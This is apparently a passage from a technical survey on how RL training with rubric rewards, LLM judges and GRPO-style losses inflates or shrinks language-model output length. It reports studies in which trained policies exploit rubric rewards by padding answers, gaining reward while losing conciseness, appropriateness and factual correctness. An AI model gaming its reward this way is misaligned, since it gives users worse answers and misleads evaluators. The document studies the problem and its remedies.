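A language model that acts as a judge can also favour longer answers. AlpacaEval, an automatic test of chat models, has a judge compare a model's answers with a baseline model's and reports the *win rate*, the share of comparisons the model wins. *RainbowPO* (2024) explains that developers can raise the win rate just by making their model's outputs longer.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects for this with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the instruction and the difference in length. In simplified form, it is

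$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a+c(x)+b\,f(\Delta\ell).$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model wins, $a$ measures the model's quality relative to the baseline, $c(x)$ depends on the instruction, and $f(\Delta\ell)$ is a function of the length difference. Setting the length term to zero gives an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. For example, suppose $a$ is −0.2, the instruction term is zero and the length term is 0.6. The sum is 0.4, which gives a win rate of 60 per cent. Without the length term, the sum is −0.2 and the win rate is 45 per cent.

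The correction brought AlpacaEval's ranking of models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers. *RainbowPO* gives the rank correlation as 0.93 before the correction and 0.98 after it, while *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* gives 0.94 and 0.98. This suggests that the judge favoured longer answers more than the voters did, though the voters may have favoured them too. The regression cannot distinguish padding from useful detail, so if a model's answers are longer because they explain more, the correction removes some of the credit they deserve.

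Judges can also miss verbosity when asked about it directly. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, created 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with reference labels for six qualities, including response length. Gemini-3-Flash, used as the judge, identified 70 per cent of the answers that were too brief but only 14 per cent of those that were too verbose. The result comes from one judge on a small artificial dataset, but it suggests that adding a criterion against padding to a rubric may have little effect.

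### Why extra text raises a rubric reward

The houseplant rubric assigns 3 of its 8 points to the criterion on overwatering, 2 to wet soil, 2 to other causes and 1 to plain language. The table shows an invented answer that grows in stages.

| Answer | Sentences | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "You are probably overwatering it." | 1 | 0.50 |
| Adds how to feel whether the soil is too wet | 2 | 0.75 |
| Adds "Pests, low light and cold draughts can also turn leaves yellow." | 3 | 1.00 |
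| Adds nine sentences on pots, fertiliser and misting, some of them wrong | 12 | 1.00 |

The second sentence helps the owner check the diagnosis. The third adds just as much reward, though it only lists causes and doesn't help the owner decide which one applies. The last nine sentences make the answer worse, but no criterion penalizes them, so the reward stays the same.

The policy's prompt doesn't normally include the rubric, so the policy cannot learn to stop exactly when it has met every criterion. If each extra sentence has some chance of meeting another criterion and almost no chance of making the answer fail one it already met, writing more raises the expected reward. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the same incentive for rewards in general. Surface features such as length are easier to produce than better reasoning, so training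 tends to amplify them.

### Longer answers in medical training

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with GRPO on medical questions, each with its own rubric. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

They also used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 of the rubrics. An answer meets a presence criterion by including something, such as a list of three symptoms or advice to see a doctor, and meets an absence criterion by avoiding something, such as false statements or invented details. The table shows how much weight each kind had and how often the policy's answers satisfied it.

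| Criteria | Share of weight | Satisfied before training | Satisfied after training | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% | 0.53 |
| Absence | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% | about 0 |

Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the correlations by comparing answers to the same prompt from eight stages of training, so that differences between easy and hard questions would not distort the result. However, answers became longer and satisfied more presence criteria during training, and any two quantities that rise together will be correlated. The researchers claim only a correlation, and say that testing the cause would require an intervention such as changing the weights.

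When given the rubric, models from the same panel of three preferred the trained policy's answers to those of the base model (in these rubric experiments, an instruction-tuned model before rubric training) on 85.8 per cent of prompts. They preferred the base model's answers on 78.4 per cent when they did not have the rubric. On a scale of 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

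The drop in factual correctness may reflect a larger number of claims rather than less reliable ones. Answers that met more presence criteria contained more incorrect claims but also more claims overall, and the share of errors was almost unrelated to the number of these criteria met. The judges' instructions defined the scale by the number of errors, so a long answer with six errors in sixty claims would score lower than a short one with two errors in twenty, although the error rate is the same.

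The judges' preference for the base model also depends on those instructions, which were to rate conciseness and to rank a short, accurate answer above a long list with several mistakes. These instructions are reasonable for medical advice, but a judge with different priorities might choose differently.

The accuracy of the judge used in training also mattered. Mahmoud and colleagues compared GPT-OSS-120B with GPT-4o-mini, a weaker judge that more often accepted a vague mention when the criterion required a specific claim. This leniency makes it easier to increase the reward by adding text. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weaker judge and 0.95 with the stronger one.

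### Coverage and precision

In information retrieval, *recall* is the share of relevant items that a search finds, and *precision* is the share of found items that are relevant. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Eat Your Precision* that the usual rubric rewards measure only recall. These rewards measure how much of the desired content an answer covers, but not how much of the answer is worth reading.

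Their alternative, the FORK reward, also measures precision. A model splits the answer into units of about one sentence and matches them to the criteria they help to satisfy. Each criterion has one credit to divide equally among its matching sentences, so five sentences that make the same point get a fifth of a credit each. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the judge sets for the answer. Precision $P$ is the share of sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. The reward combines it with recall $R$:

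$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P+R}.$$

This $\beta$ sets the weight of recall relative to precision and is unrelated to the KL penalty. At $\beta=1$, the two count equally. If only three of the twelve sentences in the longest houseplant answer are necessary and correct, its precision is 0.25 and its reward falls from 1.00 to 0.40. The one-sentence answer, with a recall of 0.50 and a precision of 1, gets 0.67.

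Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several rewards and had GPT-5.4, which saw no rubric, compare the trained models' answers with the base model's. They also tried three variants of the usual coverage reward. The first added new criteria during training. The second added two general criteria, one against unnecessary content and one against factual errors. The third gave absence criteria more weight. The table shows the results for medical questions.

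| Reward | Recall | Precision | Length relative to base model | Win rate against base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 22.6% | 46.6% | 1.0 | – |
| Ordinary coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.8 | 3.1% |
| Coverage, new criteria during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 3.6 | 10.6% |
| Coverage, two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 3.5 | 4.3% |
| Coverage, more weight on absence criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 3.7 | 8.5% |
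| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 1.5 | 68.0% |

FORK kept most of the gain in recall, with answers only about 1.5 times as long as the base model's. The paper's abstract reports a rise in win rate from 10.6 to 68.0 per cent, but the 10.6 per cent is for the variant that adds criteria during training. The ordinary coverage reward had a win rate of 3.1 per cent.

Mahmoud and colleagues had suggested giving absence criteria more weight, among other interventions, but this barely changed the length. The imbalance in weights is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Existing absence criteria may not mention padding, and the result for the two general criteria suggests that a judge may overlook padding even when a criterion mentions it. FORK instead has the judge assess the answer sentence by sentence, so it doesn't rely on one verdict about verbosity.

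On science questions, the ordinary coverage reward made answers only 1.7 times as long, and they won 38.6 per cent of comparisons. FORK's answers won 61.5 per cent. Both the size of the problem and the benefit of FORK evidently depend on the subject.

The win rates also vary greatly with the judge's instructions. Ryu and colleagues first gave GPT-5.4 the same instructions as the judges in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues. When they tried a different set, FORK's win rate in medicine rose from 68.0 to 84.8 per cent. The win rate of a version of FORK that measured precision with fixed criteria for each prompt rose from 20.7 to 88.6 per cent, even though its answers were nearly twice as long as FORK's. Ryu and colleagues didn't test the ordinary coverage reward with the new instructions, so its very low win rate may partly reflect the original ones.

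FORK also uses the rubric to judge whether a sentence is necessary, and the rubric can be incomplete. If no criterion mentions that yellow leaves sometimes indicate a disease that can spread to other plants, a sentence about that disease may count as unnecessary. A precision reward will therefore remove useful content that the rubric omits, along with padding.

### Does making answers shorter solve the problem?

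Long answers may be a symptom of a faulty reward rather than the source of the harm. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this by training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics. It measured coverage with criteria written for each question, and *appropriateness* with separate criteria from physicians that were not used in training. An appropriate answer might state clearly that the patient needs emergency care.

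When the reward was the usual sum of criteria, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0 and the answers became about four times as long. Halving the limit on output length during training made these longer answers 42 per cent shorter, but appropriateness was still only 27.1.

Changing how the judge combined the criteria helped more. The researchers grouped the criteria without rewording them and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. A policy could not then make up for a missed emergency referral by meeting easier criteria in the same group. This raised appropriateness to 34.9. Asking the judge instead for one overall score for the unchanged list raised it to 36.7. The full method, which also rewrites each group and adds conditions for failing it, reached 36.8. Although more appropriate, its answers were still more than three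 times as long as the untrained model's.

This is good evidence that a length limit alone does not repair the reward, but weaker evidence that length does no harm, because the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. All the trained versions that combined criteria in a new way also scored well below the untrained model's 54.1 for appropriateness. FORK may succeed partly because it changes which sentences earn reward, rather than only limiting how many the policy writes.

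The researchers also showed directly that extra text raises the reward. They edited the untrained model's answers and had the judge score them again, so only the text differed. In 300 medical cases, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Adding correct and relevant material that no criterion requested raised the reward in four domains, with gains ranging from 10.8 points in science to 22.7 in medicine. The judge apparently gave credit for some of this material under existing criteria.

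These edits are stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation across training is, but they test only the reward, not what a policy will learn from it. Training lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in creative and other writing tasks. The researchers don't know why it rose in writing.

Two judges without a rubric, GPT-5.6-luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also disagreed about the results in science. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90.3 per cent of comparisons, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in 1.2 per cent. Both judges preferred the untrained model in medicine and almost always preferred the trained model in writing.

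### Can rubric training make answers shorter?

Answers became shorter in an experiment by Rao and Callison-Burch. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to follow complex instructions, using rubrics written by human experts, which averaged 7.4 criteria each. On 81 validation prompts, the average response fell 33 per cent, from 1,097 to 733 tokens, while the rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795.

The shorter responses came from the checkpoint with the best validation score, halfway through training. Across all 50 training steps, length went up and down with no detectable trend, so the result doesn't show that the reward steadily favoured brevity. The gain in score is also uncertain, because the researchers used the same prompts to choose the checkpoint and to measure the gain. With a different judge and newly generated responses, the gain was smaller and not statistically significant.

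Even so, summing criteria evidently doesn't always make answers longer. The biggest gains were on criteria about style, phrasing and format, which a policy often can't satisfy by adding information. If a prompt asks for exactly three sentences, for example, extra sentences lower the reward. The training was also much shorter than the 300 steps in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, so the policy had less opportunity to exploit the reward. The study didn't test either explanation, and the training algorithm can change output length independently of the reward.

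### When is a longer answer better?

A longer answer is better if the added text improves it by some measure other than the training reward. That measure must also be free of length bias, or padding will raise the score. This is hard to achieve, as several of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested had gone from favouring long answers to favouring short ones.

Ryu and colleagues deleted sentences from 40 of the base model's medical answers, which contained 723 sentences in total, starting with those that FORK's method marked as unnecessary. They could remove about 40 per cent of the text with almost no loss of coverage. Much of the text therefore added almost no coverage even before training, though some of it may still have helped readers in ways that the rubric didn't measure.

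Another way is to compare different kinds of long output, as *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* does for models that answer questions about images. Wordier answers without step-by-step reasoning were no more accurate than short ones. Longer answers that worked through the problem beat the short ones in four of eight skill areas for models with 2 billion parameters, but in only one of eight for models with 4 billion. The short answers came from DatologyAI's own models, so the company has an interest in the result. But the distinction between wordiness and reasoning fits DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose accuracy improved as it spent more steps on hard problems.

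For open-ended questions, the value of extra detail depends on what the reader wants. ResearchQA, a set of research questions, scores answers on criteria that favour breadth. In experiments by Ryu and colleagues, a coverage reward raised the share of these criteria that answers met from 48.3 to 64.4 per cent, while FORK reached 58.9 per cent. But when GPT-5.4 compared each method's answers with the base model's without using a rubric, it preferred FORK's in 67.1 per cent of comparisons and the coverage reward's broader answers in only 16.1 per cent. A researcher who wanted a thorough survey of the literature might disagree with GPT-5.4.

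## Can the training algorithm itself change output length?

Output length can change during reinforcement fine-tuning even if the reward doesn't depend on length. The original form of GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each rollout, which weakens the penalty on long wrong answers and strengthens the reinforcement of short correct ones. Removing this kind of average made outputs shorter in one set of experiments and longer in another. Token limits and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards also affect length. The reward can still have a larger effect than the algorithm. In a study of audio reasoning that used GRPO, length fell towards zero with one reward and grew unchecked with another.

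### How GRPO averages over tokens

*DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, writes out the original GRPO objective. Without the KL penalty, and with $L_i$ for the number of tokens in rollout $i$, it is

$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\min\left(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\right)\right].$$

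The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy generated the rollout, and $\varepsilon$ sets the clipping range. Training minimises the loss $-J$. At the start of an update every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect and each token has weight $\hat{A}_i/L_i$, apart from the factor $1/G$ that all rollouts share.

Suppose a group has two correct and two wrong answers, with rewards of 1 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1.

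| Rollout | Tokens | Advantage | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 100 | +1 | +0.01 |
| Long and correct | 1,000 | +1 | +0.001 |
| Short and wrong | 100 | −1 | −0.01 |
| Long and wrong | 1,000 | −1 | −0.001 |

The long wrong answer has ten times as many tokens as the short one, so dividing by length gives each of its tokens a tenth of the weight, and the total weight on each answer is the same. But an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so treating the two mistakes equally would require the same weight on every token. Dividing by length therefore in effect penalizes the long mistake a tenth as much as the short one. When both answers are correct, it reinforces the short one ten times as much as the long one.

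These two tendencies can cancel out. In this group, the update raises the short correct answer as strongly as it lowers the short wrong one, so if all four answers are equally likely, the total probability of short answers stays the same. The tendencies don't cancel if the policy usually fails or usually succeeds. In the simplified policy with one logit per answer, suppose half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones are short. If the policy is right 25 per cent of the time, a small update makes its average output longer, because most short answers are wrong and lose probability. Even the long wrong answer becomes slightly more common, although its advantage is negative. If the policy is right 75 per cent of the time, the average output becomes shorter. Without the division by length, the average would stay the same in both cases.

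### Dr. GRPO

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that this bias explains part of the growth in length that other researchers had attributed to better reasoning. They start from the gradient of the expected reward. For one prompt, with $\bar r$ for the group's mean reward, it is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(r-\bar r)\sum_{t=1}^{L}\nabla\ln\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\right].$$

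Neither the length nor the standard deviation appears as a divisor. Subtracting the mean makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction.

Their corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), therefore uses $r_i-\bar r$ as the advantage. It also divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of by $L_i$. In the example, the advantages become +0.5 and −0.5. With a constant of 1,000, every token has a weight of +0.0005 or −0.0005, whatever the length of its rollout.

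To test this, the researchers trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics problems with both algorithms, using no KL penalty and a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Under both algorithms, outputs grew longer as the reward rose. With GRPO, they kept growing after the reward began to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this later growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were also much shorter than GRPO's, with no loss of accuracy. A version of Llama-3.2-3B with extra pretraining on mathematics showed a similar difference in length.

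The reduction in wrong answers fits the proposed mechanism well. However, Dr. GRPO removes division by both length and the standard deviation, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes. The initial growth must have another cause, since it occurred under both algorithms.

Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same bias as in GRPO in five widely used open-source implementations of PPO, which divide by the length of the response even though PPO's formula doesn't. They suspect that programmers carried the practice over from pretraining, where every text fills a context of fixed length and the division makes no difference. Replications of DeepSeek-R1-Zero that used PPO and in which outputs grew are therefore not independent evidence that the reward caused the growth.

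If the account is right, wrong answers should be the main source of extra length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a model trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct responses. This fits the prediction, but including incorrect responses also changes the training signal in other ways. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on correct answers with training on wrong ones, and found the same pattern in performance with Dr. GRPO's correction as without it. The bias therefore does not seem to have caused the differences in accuracy in that study.

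### What DAPO weights instead

DAPO, the algorithm that the paper of that name introduces, also stops averaging within each rollout. It adds up the contributions of all tokens in the group and divides by their total number. With $\ell_{i,t}$ for the clipped term inside the sum above, the objective is

$$J_{\text{DAPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{G}L_i}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\ell_{i,t}\right].$$

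DAPO also raises the upper clipping limit. In the example, each of the 2,200 tokens has a weight of 1/2,200, either positive or negative. The two long rollouts together have 91 per cent of the total absolute weight, compared with 50 per cent under GRPO.

DAPO weights tokens within a group the same way Dr. GRPO does, but the two algorithms differ between groups. DAPO divides by the group's total token count, so a token counts for less when the rollouts for its prompt are long. Dr. GRPO divides by the same constant for every prompt.

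DAPO uses token-level averaging to help the policy learn more from long, successful reasoning and to penalise very long rollouts that have degenerated into gibberish or repetition, not to make answers short. With the original average, length and token entropy both rose in a way the paper describes as unhealthy. Token-level averaging made the growth in length steadier but added little accuracy, raising the score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, from 41 to 42 per cent.

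### Cutting off long outputs

Training runs have a maximum output length to limit compute. A mathematics solution that reaches the limit usually has no final answer, so a simple checker marks it as wrong. Length therefore affects the reward even though it isn't in the reward formula. If long rollouts often hit the limit, the policy can increase its reward by writing shorter solutions.

The penalty for cut-off rollouts can fall on sound reasoning that needed a few more tokens. It is also weak per token, because the original GRPO divides it by the rollout's length, and cut-off rollouts have the maximum length. With a limit of 20,480 tokens and an advantage of −1, the weight is about −0.00005 per token.

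*DAPO* tested two alternatives on the base model Qwen2.5-32B. *Overlong filtering* excludes cut-off rollouts from the loss, so the update neither encourages nor discourages them. Adding it to ordinary GRPO raised the AIME score from 30 to 36 per cent and made training more stable. Filtering also removes the penalty for reaching the length limit, which could allow outputs to grow longer.

*Soft overlong punishment* restores some of that pressure by adding a penalty to the reward before the rollout reaches the limit:

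$$r_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}0 & L\le 16{,}384\\[2pt] \dfrac{16{,}384-L}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384<L\le 20{,}480\\[6pt] -1 & L>20{,}480.\end{cases}$$

This system gives a correct answer a reward of 1 and a wrong answer −1. At 18,432 tokens, the length penalty is 0.5, so a correct answer still receives 0.5. Adding this penalty raised the AIME score from 38 to 41 per cent. The researchers added their changes one after another, so each gain depends partly on the changes already in place.

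### Dividing by the standard deviation

Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation changes how much each prompt contributes to the update. With a reward of 0 or 1 and a success rate of $s$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{s(1-s)}$. If eight of 16 rollouts succeed, the standard deviation is 0.5, and dividing by it doubles the advantages. If only one succeeds, it is 0.24, and the advantages grow by a factor of about four. The single correct rollout then has an advantage of +3.87, and each wrong one has −0.26.

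Dividing by the standard deviation gives very hard and very easy prompts more influence, which Liu, Chen and colleagues call a difficulty bias. This bias has no fixed effect on length, because hard prompts might reward longer reasoning while a brief answer may be enough for easy ones. In the simplified policy, dividing by length lengthens outputs on prompts where the policy usually fails and shortens them where it usually succeeds. Dividing by the standard deviation as well strengthens both effects.

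Because the division gives slight preferences in the reward as much influence as strong ones, even a small length term can matter. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, derive the advantage for a reward of $R+\lambda S$, where $R$ measures success, $S$ is higher for shorter answers and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the length term. If every rollout in a group is correct, their formula reduces to

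$$\hat{A}=\frac{S-\bar S}{\sigma_S},$$

where $\bar S$ and $\sigma_S$ are the mean and standard deviation of $S$ in the group. The strength $\lambda$ has cancelled out, and length alone decides which rollouts the update reinforces.

### Testing the length division directly

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, changed the loss while keeping the other training conditions fixed. They first compared GRPO with Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a later algorithm that compares the probabilities of whole responses. Its ratio is

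$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/L_i},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the rollouts. When they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that can read images, GRPO made its responses longer and GSPO made them shorter.

GSPO also divides each rollout's contribution by its length, $L_i$. LUSPO undoes this by multiplying the contribution by $L_i$ and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged. It produced longer responses than GSPO in two text models.

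| Model | Mean tokens, GSPO | Mean tokens, LUSPO | AIME 2024, GSPO | AIME 2024, LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 | 3,940 | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 | 76.7% | 83.6% |

This comparison isolates the effect of length division better than the Dr. GRPO experiment, which removed two terms at once. The reward included a penalty for overlong outputs, but the penalty was the same in both conditions and applied only near the 32,768-token limit, so it is unlikely to explain a difference of more than 50 per cent in average length.

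The result seems to contradict Liu, Chen and colleagues, because removing the division made outputs longer instead of shorter. Liu, Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to clipping. GRPO clips individual tokens, whereas GSPO clips entire rollouts. The settings they used let probabilities rise slightly further than they could fall before clipping applied, so GSPO clipped more wrong answers than correct ones. Correct answers then dominated the update, and among those the division favours short ones. They argue that in GRPO, correct and wrong answers roughly balance, so the bias has little effect.

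This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test GRPO without the length division, so only their argument supports the claim that the bias is minor there. The Dr. GRPO runs suggest that the two divisions together can matter.

The training data also affected whether responses grew or shrank. GSPO shortened the image model's responses when the researchers trained the model only on ViRL39K, a set of questions about charts, diagrams and science, but lengthened them when they added problems from a harder mathematics set. The researchers suggest that the added problems reward more complex reasoning.

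### When GRPO makes outputs shorter

In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to answer multiple-choice questions about recordings. When they used ordinary GRPO and rewarded the correct choice and the required format, response length fell almost to zero over 400 steps as the model learned to give very brief justifications or hardly any.

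They also trained the model with an additional reward from rubrics that assessed its reasoning. Without a length penalty, responses now grew longer throughout training, and their length became less stable. The researchers describe this growth as unbounded, although the run capped responses at 1,024 tokens. Adding a penalty for long reasoning kept the length within a narrow range.

Yu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the reward, which a model can earn by stating a choice without useful reasoning. The rubrics encouraged longer reasoning because it could satisfy more criteria. This contrast shows that changing the reward can reverse the trend in output length under GRPO. The loss may also have contributed, since dividing it by response length could shorten the answers of a policy that is already right most of the time. The study did not vary how the loss treats length, so it can't rule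 this out.

The model still learned with shorter answers. Ordinary GRPO raised accuracy on MMAU, a test of audio understanding, from 65.2 to 75.2 per cent. With rubrics that the researchers updated during training, accuracy reached 77.2 per cent without the length penalty and 78.0 per cent with it. So most of the gain on this test came without long reasoning, though long reasoning may matter more for questions that take several steps of inference.

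### Does reasoning grow longer because it helps?

DeepSeek argues that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's outputs grew because extra steps helped on hard problems. If so, the reward favoured length indirectly. The Dr. GRPO runs give this some support, since length and reward still rose together after Liu, Chen and colleagues removed the biased terms. The comparison with ordinary GRPO also supports the other explanation, that the biased terms lengthen outputs, because ordinary GRPO kept lengthening them when there was little further improvement.

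In *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (2025), an earlier pilot study, Liu, Chen and colleagues found that models had "Aha moments", in which they stop to reconsider their work, before any reinforcement learning. They later found the same behaviour in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. R1-Zero reconsidered its work more often, but its responses were not necessarily more accurate when it did. These findings weaken one argument that the extra length reflected a new ability. They don't rule out that the length was useful, because reinforcement learning may still have taught R1-Zero when to reconsider.

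The LUSPO results seem to favour the view that longer reasoning helps, and Liu, Yin and colleagues argue that longer responses let the model explore more ways to solve a problem. However, the new loss changed how the model learned from every rollout, so it could have raised accuracy and length separately. In the image model, GRPO lengthened responses and GSPO shortened them, yet their average scores on six benchmarks were similar, at 44.0 and 43.6 per cent. LUSPO averaged 45.6 per cent.

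Li and colleagues attribute much of the growth in length to inefficient reasoning. In their account, a policy writes a very long solution because the extra work slightly improves its chance of being right, and an ordinary correctness reward favors even a small improvement. Their GRPO formula does not divide by response length, so if their code follows it, that division cannot have caused the excess length in their experiments.

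The table compares three training methods after 800 steps: standard GRPO, training under a strict token limit, and the paper's own method, which reduces the reward for responses that are long relative to their group. MATH500 is a set of generally easier competition problems.

| Training method | AIME 2024 score | AIME 2024 tokens | MATH500 score | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
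| Li and colleagues' method | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |
| Limit of 8,000 tokens | 34.8 | 6,684 | 87.6 | 2,918 |
| Limit of 4,000 tokens | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |

The method scored slightly higher than standard GRPO with about a third fewer tokens on AIME and less than half as many on MATH500, so much of the length of standard GRPO's outputs was unnecessary. The strict limits barely affected the MATH500 score but lowered the AIME score by 6 to 9 points, so some of the long reasoning was evidently useful on the harder problems.

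## What reduces collapse and length inflation, and at what cost?

Most remedies change the reward so that training favors varied outputs or penalizes long ones. Several work well on the tasks where researchers tested them, and a few also raise accuracy. But a bonus for variety can spread probability over wrong answers as well as right ones, and in one experiment a length penalty left a model overconfident and less accurate.

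### Stronger KL penalties and entropy bonuses

The simplest remedy for collapse is a stronger KL penalty. It reduces the effect of small differences in reward, but it also limits the improvement training is meant to produce and preserves any imbalance the starting model has among good answers. In Kirk and colleagues' work on summaries, a stronger penalty made the output both worse and less varied.

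An entropy bonus adds a multiple of the policy's entropy to the objective:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]+\eta\,H(\pi).$$

An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading probability over any answers, including wrong ones. Without a KL penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r/\eta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\eta$ is the weight of the bonus. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.2, right answers get a reward of 1, wrong answers get 0 and there are 100 possible wrong answers. Each right answer is then about 148 times as likely as each wrong one. The policy is right 94 per cent of the time if the question has ten right answers, but 60 per cent of the time if it has only one.

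Gai and colleagues found a similar pattern in practice. For four tasks, they estimated how many different correct solutions a typical problem has, then measured how an entropy bonus changed pass@8. In Countdown, the model must combine three or four given numbers to reach a target.

| Task | Correct solutions per problem | Change in pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0% |
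| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown-3 | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

An entropy *penalty*, which rewards the policy for being more certain, did the reverse, helping on mathematics and hurting on Countdown. Four tasks are weak evidence for a general rule, and they differ in more than their number of solutions, but the results go in the direction the formula predicts. A developer who trains on mixed prompts would need to know which ones have several good answers.

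### Extra reward for unlikely correct answers

Differential smoothing, the method that Gai and colleagues propose, treats right and wrong answers differently. It changes the advantage of rollout $i$ to

$$\hat{A}_i^{\text{DS}}=\begin{cases}\hat{A}_i-\gamma_p\ln\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x) & \text{if } y_i \text{ is correct}\\[2pt] \hat{A}_i+\gamma_n\ln\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x) & \text{if } y_i \text{ is wrong,}\end{cases}$$

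where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the rollouts. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so a correct answer gets a bonus, and a less likely one gets a larger bonus. At $\gamma_p=0.03$, the value they used for Countdown, a correct answer gains 0.02 if its probability was 0.5 and 0.21 if it was 0.001. A wrong answer gets a penalty that grows as the answer becomes less likely, which stops the errors from spreading out.

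On mathematics benchmarks, this raised pass@1 by 0.2 to 2.9 per cent and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7 per cent compared with ordinary GRPO. The researchers also compared both methods with the base model, which is relevant to the dispute over whether base models solve more problems given enough attempts. The table gives each trained model's lead over the base model in percentage points.

| Attempts per problem | Ordinary GRPO | Differential smoothing |
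|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.5 | +12.7 |
| 16 | +7.5 | +7.4 |
| 128 | +10.3 | +9.8 |
| 2,048 | +0.7 | +4.0 |
| 8,192 | −3.8 | +1.6 |

The GRPO model fell behind the base model after about 2,000 attempts, but the model trained with differential smoothing stayed ahead of the base model throughout. Reinforcement learning therefore does not have to make a model fall behind its base model, although lucky guesses can account for some successes over thousands of attempts. The paper says differential smoothing beats GRPO at every number of attempts, but in this comparison it was slightly behind GRPO between 16 and 128 attempts.

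The method needs each answer to be marked right or wrong, so a developer using a graded reward, such as a rubric score, would have to choose a cut-off. It may also favour long answers. Because log-probabilities add up over tokens, a correct solution of 400 tokens gets about twice the bonus of a 200-token one whose tokens are equally predictable. If the code follows the formula literally, this way of reducing collapse adds a length bias among correct answers. The main results are pass rates, which can't show whether that happened.

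### Inverse probability scaling

Sinha and colleagues counteract the advantage of common answers by dividing each reward by the answer's share of the group:

$$\tilde r_i=\frac{r_i}{\max(\hat p(o_i),\,\varepsilon)}.$$

Here $o_i$ is the outcome of rollout $i$, such as the diagnosis it reaches, $\hat p(o_i)$ is the share of rollouts with that outcome, and $\varepsilon$ prevents extreme values. Suppose 16 rollouts answer the houseplant question. Ten answer overwatering and two answer poor drainage, which are both correct and receive a reward of 1. The other four give a wrong answer and receive 0. Ordinary GRPO gives all twelve correct rollouts an advantage of +0.58. With scaling at $\varepsilon=0.1$, the rewards become 1.6 for overwatering, 8 for drainage and 0 for the wrong answer. The advantages are then −0.17, +2.54 and −0.85, so the update makes the overwatering answer rarer even though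 it is correct.

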